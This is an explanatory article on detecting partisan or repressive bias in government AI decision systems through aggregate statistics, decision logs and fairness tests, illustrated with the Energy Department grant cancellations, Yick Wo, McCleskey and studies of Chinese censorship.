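# Monitoring an AI's government decisions in aggregate to detect partisan or repressive bias

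## What is aggregate monitoring of an AI's government decisions?

Aggregate monitoring means analysing many decisions by one system or agency together to find patterns that no single decision shows. In government, these decisions include who receives a benefit, whose tax return to audit, which building permits to approve and which projects keep their grants. Officials have long made such decisions in bulk, and citizens have long suspected some officials of favouring their own side. AI systems now do part of this work, sometimes recommending an outcome to an official and sometimes deciding the case themselves. Because one system may handle every claim in a country, a bias in it can affect more people than the bias of one clerk. It is also easier to measure if the agency keeps good records.

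A politically biased AI could treat the governing party's voters better than other people, or penalise people who protest, and still give an ordinary-looking reason for every decision. This can happen without anyone ordering it. A system trained on past decisions can learn the favouritism in them, and a poorly designed rule can harm one party's voters more than others because of where they live.

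An AI might rule on 10,000 benefit claims a year for one agency, or about 40 each working day. Someone who suspects political bias could examine one claim, all the agency's claims, or the whole country's political system.

### Three levels of observation

A tester can check a single decision by giving the AI the same claim twice, changing only a detail that reveals the applicant's party, and comparing the answers. This takes almost no computing time, so the agency could run one such test every day, or thousands before the system goes live. An official or a judge needs hours to read a real case file properly, so that mostly happens when a claimant appeals.

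The paired claims show whether the AI reacts to the one detail the tester changed. But most benefit forms don't mention a party. If the AI refuses people who lack a formal tenancy agreement, and those people mostly live in cities that vote for the opposition, both versions of the claim get the same answer and opposition voters are still refused more often.

The middle level covers all 10,000 claims. An analyst can compute approval rates by district, average delays and the frequency of each reason for refusal, and can check whether any of these shifted after an election or a software update. With about 830 claims a month, analysts can realistically do this monthly or quarterly, though small groups need longer periods. Most of the cost is in the initial work of getting legal access to the records, cleaning them, protecting the privacy of the people in them and hiring a few analysts. Repeating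 the analysis the next month costs little.

The next level up is the regime-level index, a score for how democratic a whole country is. V-Dem (a research institute in Sweden) and Freedom House (an American non-profit) publish such scores once a year. They are free to read, but producing them takes a large network of country experts, who judge things like elections, courts and the press. A few hundred wrongly refused benefit claims in one agency will not change a country's score.

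A country's good overall rating is also weak evidence about any particular AI system. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) distinguish authoritarian regimes from authoritarian practices, which can occur anywhere. They traced the development and use of six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They expected the features that enable repression to differ strongly between regimes, but found features such as weak human oversight and the use of administrative data for law enforcement in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations. The six cases were hand-picked and studied through public documents, so they don't show how common such systems are, but they do show that a country's overall rating isn't enough to judge a single agency.

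### Partisan tilt and repressive tilt

*Partisan tilt* is a systematic difference in treatment between people or places with different political allegiances. Suppose half of the 10,000 claims come from districts that lean towards the government and half from districts that lean towards the opposition. The AI approves 70% of claims from the government's districts (3,500) and 66% from the opposition's (3,300). The opposition's districts get 200 fewer approvals, but each refusal could look normal on its own.

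That gap is a *disparity*, a measured difference in outcomes between groups that may or may not be due to bias. Perhaps the opposition's districts are richer, so more of their claimants earn too much to qualify. Evidence of partisan tilt always involves a comparison, so an approval rate of 66% alone is not evidence of it.

*Repressive tilt* is a systematic tendency to restrict or punish dissent, whichever party it comes from. Suppose the AI starts suspending payments to claimants whom the police have recorded at demonstrations. If farmers who vote for the government and students who vote against it both protest, and both lose their payments at the same rate, the gap between the parties is zero, and an analyst who compares only government districts with opposition districts will find no bias. To detect the problem, the analyst has to compare protesters with similar claimants who did not protest.

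Sometimes even that comparison isn't available, because the burden falls on everyone. Suppose the agency demands every claimant's social media accounts and tells them that the AI reads them. Approval rates may not change, because people stop posting complaints before the AI has anything to punish. Sania and colleagues call this "anticipatory repression", meaning pre-emptive coercion, intimidation and harassment that serve to maintain control. They distinguish it from "boundary control", the drawing of political and social categories that shut particular populations out. Boundary control should usually leave a gap between groups in the records, but anticipatory repression may not. In that case, the useful comparisons are with the same agency a year earlier, with a similar agency elsewhere, or with what the law allows.

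Partisan and repressive bias can also occur together, as when an agency cuts off protesters, nearly all of whom support one party. Neither definition depends on motive.

### How far governments already use AI in decisions

The best public count comes from the United States, where federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank analysis of those lists, found that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses for 2025, up 69% from 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611, but counts 56 agencies and a 105% rise from 1,757 uses in 2024. The percentages in the Brookings analysis imply a 2024 total of roughly 2,100.

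The growth rate deserves little weight in any case. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 reported AI uses to 425, an increase its spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting.

Most of the entries don't involve deciding anyone's case. The relevant ones are mainly among the 445 that agencies label "high-impact", meaning that the AI serves as the "principal basis" of a consequential decision or action. At the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, 17 uses support service delivery and benefits processing. Brookings found that, among all uses with a reported stage of deployment, nearly 60% were still pilots or at an earlier stage. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency limits the risks.

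The "principal basis" test probably leaves out systems that should be counted. Agencies listed another 110 uses that looked high-impact but that they decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow". An AI that ranks claims for an official who nearly always agrees with the ranking might not be labeled high-impact and still shape all 10,000 outcomes. The inventory also omits the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body whose staff used a chatbot to help choose which humanities grants to cancel.

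Some of the listed uses deal with openly political subjects. FedScoop reports that two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, a federal agency for family welfare, flag grants and job descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. An elected government may change policy, and a tool that carries out an announced order is different from one that covertly favours one party's supporters. But the two could produce similar counts, because the people who lose such grants probably don't vote like the country as a whole. Whether the policy is lawful is a separate question that can't be settled with statistics.

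People outside the field have usually heard of Albania's case, which amounts to much less than the headlines suggested. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an avatar from the state's online services portal, as minister for artificial intelligence and promised public tenders that would be "100% incorruptible". Five months later Diella was still technically a chatbot, Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. In September 2026 the head of the procurement agency said that the project was "still in development" and that its technical specifications were barely finished, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026).

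The government's own account is similar. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama says that work on the new procurement system is about to begin and that humans will still make the decisions. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that Rama has also announced a second AI, Gjoni, and promised that doubters will be able to check the process by hand. So far, nobody outside the government has a set of Diella's tender decisions to analyse.

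### The decision log

An inventory only lists systems, so aggregate monitoring needs a *decision log* that records each case's input, outcome, stated reason, date and system version. Where people and software share the work, the log also has to show what the person did. For an invented claim, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Claim 4,117 | Use in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Form, payslips, address | Comparing claimants in similar circumstances |
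| Outcome | Refused after 31 days | Approval rates and delays |
| Reason given | No proof of tenancy | Finding which rule produces the refusals |
| Date | 12 March | Spotting a change after an election or a protest |
| Version | Model 3.2, instructions of 1 March | Tying a change to an update |
| Human part | Official accepted the AI's advice in 20 seconds | Separating the AI's tilt from the official's |

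In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) derive much the same contents from English administrative law, under which courts review what officials do. They insist that an agency record what actually occurs, since daily practice tends to drift from the manual. They also warn against storing everything, because indiscriminate records overwhelm reviewers and raise worries about state surveillance. Those worries are a problem for a method meant to protect dissenters.

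The version field and the human field are the easiest to neglect. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI they rely on. It would state whether the AI advises or decides and whether a person reviews every output, and log changes to the system. Caputo would also track how often officials override the AI, because an official who never overrides it probably isn't reviewing anything. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures arise in the handover between person and machine, and that a log of inputs, outputs, times and versions won't capture them.

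European law will soon require part of this monitoring. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. This requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes AI used to decide eligibility for public benefits. That date follows a July 2026 amendment that pushed the deadlines back, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

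A log can have every field filled in and still be useless or false. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 faulty versions of invented decision records, each with a single defect, and ran a standard format check on them. The check caught every version with a required field deleted and none of the others. Brandes also found a similar weakness in real records. In 18 of 25 statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content, the free text never explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample was small, and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked the coding.

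Omission is harder to catch than vagueness. Brandes cites a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the audited party is not enough to establish that nothing is missing. If our agency leaves 300 refused claims out of the log, they drop out of the *denominator*, the set of cases over which an analyst computes a rate. The approval rate then rises, and the analyst cannot recover the missing claims from the log. A separate body could partly remedy this by numbering each claim on arrival, so that omissions leave visible gaps in the sequence.

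### Two families of method

With a usable log, an analyst can compare outcomes between groups, for example by measuring whether opposition districts get fewer approvals. The log normally doesn't record how anyone votes, and a government file of citizens' party loyalties would itself be dangerous. So the analyst often has to rely on a *proxy*, a recorded attribute such as neighbourhood that helps estimate an unrecorded one such as party.

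*Clustering* does not require the analyst to start with a question. Software groups records by similarity, with no categories fixed in advance, and a person then looks at what the records in each cluster have in common. Clio, a tool that the AI company Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, works this way. In the running example, the AI refuses 3,200 claims a year. Clustering might bring together 140 refusals whose written reasons all mention a claimant's "public conduct", a category that nobody had thought to count. This cluster is only a lead, so the analyst still has to count how often such refusals occur and to whom, which again means comparing groups.

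None of this is an established discipline. The middle level, as set out here, combines parts of several research traditions: statistical studies of discrimination in policing and lending, political scientists' work on governments that steer money to their supporters, industrial quality control, privacy research and administrative law. Existing legal proposals come close to this kind of monitoring but cover it only partly. Cobbe and colleagues give only a few lines to reviewing past decisions in bulk. Caputo would require an agency to explain an update that moves approval rates past a preset threshold or shifts outcomes across protected groups, which in American law usually means race, sex or age rather than party. Much of the evidence on how well the methods work therefore comes from related problems and should be applied to political bias with some care.

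## What can thousands of decisions show that one cannot?

A politically biased AI may change only a few outcomes in every hundred, so it's hard to catch by reading files one at a time. In a version of the earlier agency example with a slightly smaller gap, the AI approves 70% of the 5,000 claims from government districts and 67% of the 5,000 from opposition districts. It therefore refuses 1,500 claims in government districts and 1,650 in opposition districts. If bias caused the difference, 150 of the refusals in opposition districts are biased, but they are mixed in with 1,500 ordinary ones, and every refusal letter gives a plausible reason.

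### Is a gap of three points more than luck?

Even a perfectly fair system would rarely approve exactly the same share of both groups, because some applicants happen to have stronger claims than others. The analyst therefore needs to know how big a gap luck alone tends to produce. The usual measure is the *standard error*, which is roughly the typical distance between the gap in the records and the gap that would emerge from an unlimited number of similar claims. For two approval rates p₁ and p₂, each computed from n claims, the formula is:

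SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

With rates of 0.70 and 0.67 and 5,000 claims in each group, the standard error is 0.93 percentage points. The 3-point gap is 3.2 times the standard error. If the AI treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about once in 800 years of claims.

The standard error also gives a range for the true gap, which will lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured gap about 95% of the time. Here the range runs from 1.2 to 4.8 points, so the analyst can be fairly confident that there is a gap, but much less confident about whether the opposition's districts lost 60 approvals or 240.

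An analyst can also work out beforehand how many claims the analysis needs. This depends on how often the analyst is willing to raise a false alarm, and on how reliably the analysis should catch a real gap (its *power*). By convention, many researchers accept false alarms 5% of the time, which means ignoring any gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors. Having an 80% chance of catching a real gap requires the true gap to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that. The number of claims needed in each group is then:

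n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 70% and 67%, this is 7.84 × 0.4311 / 0.0009, or about 3,750. The agency has 5,000 in each group, which raises the chance of detection to about 90%. The answer depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| Approval rates | Claims needed in each group | Time needed at 10,000 claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 350 | Under a month |
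| 70% and 65% | 1,370 | About 3 months |
| 70% and 67% | 3,750 | 9 months |
| 70% and 69% | 33,200 | About 6½ years |

Because the formula squares the gap, a bias one third the size takes about nine times as many claims to detect. A government could leave office before this agency had decided enough claims to detect a one-point bias. A national system that decides a million claims a year would reach that number within a month.

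All this assumes that the analyst tests the data once, after a number of claims fixed in advance, because checking every month until something looks wrong produces many more false alarms. It also assumes that the claims are independent. If they came in pairs from the same household, and the two outcomes tended to match, 5,000 claims would contain less information than 5,000 unrelated ones. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each linked group and ρ (rho) measures how similar outcomes are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the 5,000 claims count as about 3,300, and the gap shrinks from 3.2 standard errors to 2.6.

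The calculation only tests whether chance could explain a gap. A real gap can still have an innocent cause, such as higher incomes in the opposition's districts.

### The cancelled energy grants

In October 2025, the US Department of Energy cancelled hundreds of grants for clean energy projects in one batch, and the gap was far larger than in the invented agency. As far as anyone has reported, people rather than an AI chose which grants to cancel, but the arithmetic is the same.

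According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), the department cancelled 315 awards for 223 projects and put the savings at about $7.56 billion. All the awardees were based in states that President Trump lost in 2024, except one in Canada. The recipients who sued had received form letters saying that their projects didn't fit the administration's "goals, policies and priorities". A recipient who saw only that letter would have had little basis for challenging the decision, because new governments do change priorities.

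The City of Saint Paul and five other organisations argued in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that one "need not be a statistician" to see that the concentration of cancelled clean energy grants in Democratic states was no accident. But the number of grants cancelled in each state has to be compared with the number awarded there. If nearly all the grants had gone to Democratic states, neutral cuts would have fallen mostly on those states too.

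Journalists found the first usable denominator. *DOE floats new cuts to hundreds of clean energy grants* (Dabbs, Marshall and Hiar, 2025) described a leaked list of more than 600 grants marked "terminate", in both Republican and Democratic states. The trade publication Latitude Media counted 647 awards on the list, including 297 of the 321 the Department of Energy had announced as cancelled (six of those 321 had ended months earlier).

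The department did not confirm the leaked list, but in May 2026 it agreed to similar figures in another lawsuit, *Thakur v. Trump*. FactCheck.org's *Wright's Hairsplitting Statements About Canceled Energy Grants in Blue States* reports that the department reviewed about 2,300 grants, marked 624 for termination and cancelled 284 of those in October. Of the 284, 283 were in "blue" states, meaning states that voted for Kamala Harris and have two senators on the Democratic side, and one was in Canada. The other 340 were all in other states, and by mid-May the department had terminated none of them. The 284 is lower than the court's 315, probably in part because some cancelled awards, including 24 that Latitude Media found, were never on the list.

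Blue states had 283 of the 623 American grants on the list, or 45%. If an official had picked 283 of the 623 without regard to location, we would expect about 129 of them to be in blue states. In fact, all 283 were. The chance of picking only blue-state grants without regard to location is about 1 in 10¹⁸⁵, which comes from multiplying 283/623 for the first pick by 282/622 for the second, and so on for all 283 picks.

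That figure is too extreme, because the grants were not chosen independently. The news site NOTUS reported that GTI Energy lost 13 grants. GE Vernova and the Electric Power Research Institute lost 11 each, and the University of Illinois lost eight. An official who dislikes one of GTI's projects may well dislike the other 12, and a grantee's awards are usually all in its home state. If all 13 were certain to be kept or cancelled together, they would count as one choice.

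A much cruder calculation avoids this problem by counting each state once, even California, where the department cancelled 79 projects. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, named 16 states whose projects were losing funding. The Saint Paul complaint names 14 Trump-voting states with grantees on the leaked list, none of whom lost a grant in that batch. If a neutral process had chosen 16 of these 30 states, the chance of getting exactly Vought's 16 would be about 1 in 145 million, so luck is still not a serious explanation.

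Neither calculation can test the earlier step, in which the department narrowed 2,300 grants to 624. If that selection also favoured one side, a comparison within the 624 would not show it. To check for this, analysts would need to know the state of every grant in the original 2,300.

### One pattern before two judges

The pattern could still have an innocent explanation other than luck, and in January 2026 two federal judges disagreed about whether it did. Both applied *rational basis review*, a lenient test that lets the government treat groups differently if doing so has some rational connection to a legitimate aim.

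Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled first, on 12 January, in *City of Saint Paul v. Wright*. He found that cancelling the plaintiffs' grants violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. This was fairly easy to establish because the government admitted that "a primary reason" for choosing which grants to cancel in October was whether the recipient was in a blue state, and that the plaintiffs' grants were comparable to others it had left alone. Mehta also had closely matched awards to compare. In a programme to monitor methane emissions in Appalachia, for example, the department cancelled awards to recipients based in California and Illinois but kept substantively identical ones for recipients in Oklahoma and Pennsylvania.

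The government mainly argued that politics is allowed. Its lawyers compared the cancellations to "pork barrel" spending, in which members of Congress steer money to their own districts, and argued that the equal protection guarantee doesn't protect states. One of them told the court in December that the president could cancel every discretionary grant in the states that voted against him, according to Law360's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota et al v. Wright et al*. Mehta replied that the plaintiffs were grant recipients, not states. He added that pork barrel spending can serve a legitimate purpose, but the government had offered no rational link between a state's vote and its energy priorities. He called his ruling narrow, however, and said that political considerations do not by themselves make an agency's action unconstitutional.

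Judge Rita Lin considered the same batch of cancellations 18 days later, in *Thakur*. The plaintiffs showed that 98% of the cancelled awards were for work mainly in blue states, but this time the government had not made the same admissions. Lin refused to temporarily halt the cancellations, though she called the decision "a close call" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint*, 2026).

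Lin's reason was that a change of energy policy, such as a turn against renewable hydrogen, could have produced the same pattern. The department had cancelled the only two hydrogen hubs able to make clean hydrogen from renewable energy, both in blue states, and kept five other hubs that were at least partly in red states. Lin wrote that the plaintiffs lacked evidence that the surviving grants were mostly in red states and otherwise similar to the cancelled ones.

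The leaked list had already weakened the hydrogen explanation. Dabbs and colleagues reported that it also marked the other five hubs for termination, so the department's reviewers had apparently judged all seven expendable.

The May 2026 agreement then supplied most of what Lin had found missing. The department accepted that it had included grants in the October batch "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Energy Department admits canceling federal clean energy grants in blue states* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright had called the cuts "business decisions" (Daly, *Trump administration admits it canceled $7.6 billion in clean energy projects*, 2026). Wright says officials judged the projects on their merits and politics affected only the timing of the announcements. FactCheck.org asked the department whether it had since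 cancelled any red-state grants and got no direct answer.

An agency whose AI has a three-point tilt is unlikely to admit it and may not know. Its monitors would have to use the decision log to establish that the system treated comparable cases differently. The Saint Paul plaintiffs did not have to prove different treatment because it was conceded.

### When nobody states the rule

Courts drew conclusions from patterns of decisions long before computers existed. In 1880 San Francisco made it illegal to run a laundry in a wooden building without the consent of the city's board of supervisors. The rule didn't mention nationality. Yick Wo, a Chinese immigrant, had run a laundry for 22 years and held a certificate from the fire wardens, but the board refused him. It also refused about 200 other Chinese applicants, while allowing about 80 people who were not Chinese to run laundries in similar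 conditions.

In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the US Supreme Court concluded that the only explanation for the difference in treatment was hostility to the applicants' race and nationality, and it ordered Yick Wo's release from jail. One refusal would have proved little, because the supervisors had complete discretion and could have refused for many reasons. As in the Saint Paul case, however, the authorities admitted the difference and gave no reason for it.

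The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied Chinese internet censorship without any admissions from the censors. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media sites, in most cases before the censors got to them, and later checked which had disappeared (about 13%).

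King and colleagues compared removal rates across topics, particularly during sudden bursts of discussion, and found that the censors concentrated on events that might lead people to act together, such as protests. During those events, the censors removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it, and at other times they left plenty of harsh criticism online. Criticism of the government was therefore a poor predictor of removal, contrary to what many observers had assumed.

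Anyone who read a single deleted post could have inferred the wrong rule. A deleted attack on an official can look like punishment for criticism until one learns how many similar attacks survived. Calculating the deletion rate requires counting the surviving posts as well as the deleted ones, which were available only because the researchers had copied them before they were removed. The case also shows that censorship can be repressive while treating the government's supporters and critics much the same.

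King and colleagues inferred the rule that fit best among the explanations they compared, so some other rule might have fit just as well. In a 2014 follow-up study, they tested their rule by submitting their own posts to 100 Chinese sites and recording which posts the censors blocked. These tests of single decisions supported the rule they had first found in the aggregate.

### Which of the 1,650 refusals were biased?

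A pattern that is strong evidence about a system can still be weak evidence about one person's case. The best-known American ruling on this concerns Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom a Georgia jury sentenced to death for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases by David Baldus and colleagues. Defendants received the death penalty in 11% of cases with white victims and 1% of cases with Black victims. After adjusting for 39 other factors, the researchers estimated that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high if the victim was white.

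In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid but upheld McCleskey's sentence 5–4. He had to prove that the people who decided his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, and the majority held that a statewide pattern didn't prove it.

The benefits agency shows why someone might take this view. The AI refused 1,650 of the opposition's claims, and would have refused 1,500 at the government districts' refusal rate. If bias explains the whole gap, it changed the result for about 150 of the 1,650 people, or 1 in 11. A court that required each claimant to show that bias had *probably* cost them the benefit would therefore reject all 1,650 cases, even though about 150 of the claimants would be right. The pattern alone would meet that standard only if the AI refused opposition claims at more than double the government districts' rate, which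 here means over 60% of them instead of 33%.

Georgia's figures were much worse than that agency's. Justice William Brennan calculated in his dissent that 6 of every 11 people sentenced to death for killing a white person would not have received that sentence if the victim had been Black. So the majority's conclusion can't rest on this arithmetic alone.

The majority also stressed that different prosecutors and juries had decided the cases in the study, so a statewide pattern was little evidence about McCleskey's jury. This argument is weaker when one version of one AI decides all 10,000 claims, because evidence about that version bears on every decision. It is stronger if the AI only advises and 50 officials make the final decisions. A court that requires a discriminatory *purpose* may not find one in software, even if its effects are plain.

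Statistical evidence is therefore better suited to correcting the whole system than to compensating one claimant. An agency could suspend the version that produced the gap and decide the affected claims again. At two hours each, rereading 1,650 refusals would take 3,300 hours, or about a year's work for two officials. The reviewers should also sample approvals in government districts, because the gap would look the same if the AI had wrongly approved 150 claims there and treated claimants in opposition districts correctly.

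American courts have so far given the energy grant recipients much narrower relief. Mehta restored only the seven grants in the Saint Paul case, worth $27.6 million, or less than 0.4% of the money the department had cut. A later group of plaintiffs noted in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the government's admissions covered only those seven awards. In June 2026 Mehta restored another 11 grants after the government reached an agreement with their recipients, according to Farah and Marshall's *Court reinstates DOE grant funding in blue states* (2026).

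Mehta also declined to forbid similar cuts in the future. The plaintiffs pointed out that other federal agencies were targeting funds in blue states and that the Energy Department was still reviewing grants. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), issued in April, Mehta held that this didn't show an imminent threat to these particular recipients. A pattern across agencies might make another round of cuts more likely, but the law required something closer to proof that those cuts would affect the plaintiffs.

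The plaintiffs' First Amendment claim, that the government had punished the citizens of blue states for their political views, failed for a similar reason. Mehta dismissed it in January without deciding whether it was true, because the plaintiffs were relying on the rights of millions of other people. Some of those people had voted for Trump, and even the Democratic voters among them did not necessarily care about energy grants. Apparently, even when the totals make it obvious that a government has harmed a political group, these plaintiffs cannot sue on the group's behalf.

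Wright told a congressional hearing on 16 April 2026 that the department planned to appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Energy Department Will Continue Fight Over Grant Funding Cuts* (2026). The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright* listed no notice of appeal as of 22 July. The usual 60-day deadline for the government to appeal passed in early June.

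An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can examine a whole programme without waiting for an injured recipient to sue. Daly reports that the Energy Department's inspector general opened an investigation into the cancellations in December 2025.

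## When does a gap between groups show bias?

Judge Lin wanted evidence that the surviving energy grants were otherwise similar to the cancelled ones. An analyst needs the same kind of evidence about benefit claims if an AI approves 70% of those from government districts and 67% of those from opposition districts. Luck probably doesn't explain that gap, but the two groups may differ in ways that the agency is supposed to consider. Researchers have several tests for separating bias from such differences. They developed most of these tests to study racial discrimination by police and lenders, and all of them can fail in fairly ordinary circumstances.

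### The raw gap

The simplest test compares the two groups' approval rates. It assumes that the groups are equally qualified on average, which is a strong assumption about two parties' voters, who tend to differ in age, income and where they live. The analyst would like to divide approvals by the number of qualified applicants but only knows how many people applied. Researchers call this the "qualified pool" or "denominator" problem (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016, *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*).

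Averages can mislead in another way. Suppose the agency has two offices. Office 1 approves 80% of all comers and office 2 approves 40%, whichever party they support. Most of party A's voters apply at the first office and most of party B's at the second:

| | Party A: applicants | Party A: approved | Party B: applicants | Party B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | 900 | 720 | 100 | 80 |
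| Office 2 | 100 | 40 | 900 | 360 |
| Both offices | 1,000 | 760 (76%) | 1,000 | 440 (44%) |

The overall gap is 32 points, although neither office treats the parties differently. This is a version of Simpson's paradox. The usual remedy is to calculate the gap within each office and average the results, which here gives an adjusted gap of zero.

### Adjusting for too little or too much

When there are more than a few facts to adjust for, analysts normally use a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much party matters among applicants who are alike in other recorded ways. The estimate is reliable only if the records include every relevant fact. If officials consider something that the analyst can't see, and it differs between the parties, a fair decision can look biased. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018)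 describes this as the normal situation, because nobody can measure everything that matters to a decision.

Adjusting for more facts can also hide bias. Before accepting the adjusted gap of zero, the analyst should find out who made office 2 stricter, and why. If that office handles a benefit with tighter legal conditions, the adjustment is right. But suppose a minister told office 2 to demand a formal tenancy agreement, and picked that office because party B's voters use it. Adjusting for the office would then remove the effect of the minister's policy, because the AI applies the rule equally to everyone there and the gap appears only between offices.

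American lenders used to refuse mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. An analyst who adjusted for neighbourhood would have found no racial discrimination.

The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this mistake *included-variable bias*. His example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. A regression that adjusted for diplomas would probably have shrunk the racial gap, because it would mainly have compared Black employees who had diplomas with white employees who had them.

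The same thing can happen if the analyst adjusts for a score that the AI produced. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its past admissions as examples. The program reproduced the earlier selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. An analyst who compared only applicants with equal scores could easily have concluded that the program was fair.

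Jung and colleagues suggest adjusting only for how strongly the facts support the decision. They tried this on 2.2 million street stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk the people they stopped if they suspected a weapon. The researchers used data from the frisks that took place to estimate how likely each stopped person was to be carrying a weapon. They then compared frisk rates across races among people with the same estimated risk.

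Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. Adjusting for nearly everything on the officers' forms cut this ratio to about 1.2, but adjusting only for the risk that the person was armed raised it to about 2. The forms included reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but barely predicted weapons. An estimated 2.7% of the white people stopped were armed, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people.

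Jung and colleagues also calculated how much an unrecorded factor could change the result. Even one that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon would not have eliminated the gap. Critics can always propose another missing factor, and this kind of *sensitivity analysis* shows how influential it would have to be to change the result.

The method requires a decision with a clear, measurable purpose, which a frisk has and a research grant doesn't. Benefits decisions are in between, because the law defines who qualifies, but an agency usually learns whether it was right only about claims it approves and later checks. To learn about the refusals, it could ask experienced officials to decide a random sample of them again without seeing the AI's answer. If the people office 2 refused for lacking a tenancy agreement turned out to qualify as often as the people office 1 approved,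 the stricter rule would be hard to defend.

### How often do the suspicions prove right?

The economist Gary Becker proposed the *outcome test*, which doesn't require the analyst to know everything the officials knew. It compares how often officials turn out to be right about each group, rather than how often they act against it. Suppose an AI selects claimants for fraud investigations. If investigators find fraud in 30% of the cases involving party A's voters and only 15% of those involving party B's, the AI seems to be selecting party B's voters on weaker evidence.

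Becker's test assumes that the average risk among the people the AI selects is a good guide to the risk among those it only just selects. Suppose half of each party's voters have a 10% risk of having committed fraud. The other half have a risk of 60% in party A and 90% in party B. An AI that investigates everyone above 50% will select half of each party's voters, and investigators will find fraud in 60% of the party A cases and 90% of the party B cases. By Becker's test, the AI appears too quick to investigate party A's voters, even though it used the same cut-off for everyone.

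Researchers call this problem *infra-marginality*. Any bias would affect people near the cut-off, but the hit rate averages over everyone above it. In this example, the hit rates would still be 60% and 90% if the AI used a cut-off of 20% for party A and 85% for party B, or 55% for party A and 15% for party B. The same records could therefore result from equal treatment or from a severe double standard against either party.

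The test also relies on accurate findings. If investigators search harder for fraud among party B's voters, or more readily treat a missing receipt as fraud when it is theirs, party B's hit rate will rise and the AI's decisions to investigate them will look better justified than they are.

### Estimating the cut-off

Simoiu and colleagues designed the *threshold test* to avoid infra-marginality by estimating the cut-off itself. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. Their model assumes that an officer judges how likely a driver is to have contraband, such as drugs, and searches the car if that likelihood exceeds a cut-off, which may depend on the driver's race.

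Each racial group in each department then has three unknowns: the average risk, how widely risk varies between drivers, and the cut-off. But the records contain only two numbers, the search rate and the hit rate. With four groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 numbers. Simoiu and colleagues reduced the unknowns to 606 by assuming that the average risk and the spread of risk each combine a component for the driver's race with one for the department. They also assumed that the distribution of risk among drivers follows a particular family of curves.

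| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The results suggest that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on much weaker evidence than white drivers. For Asian drivers, the outcome test alone indicates discrimination, but the estimated cut-off for searching them is close to the one for white drivers.

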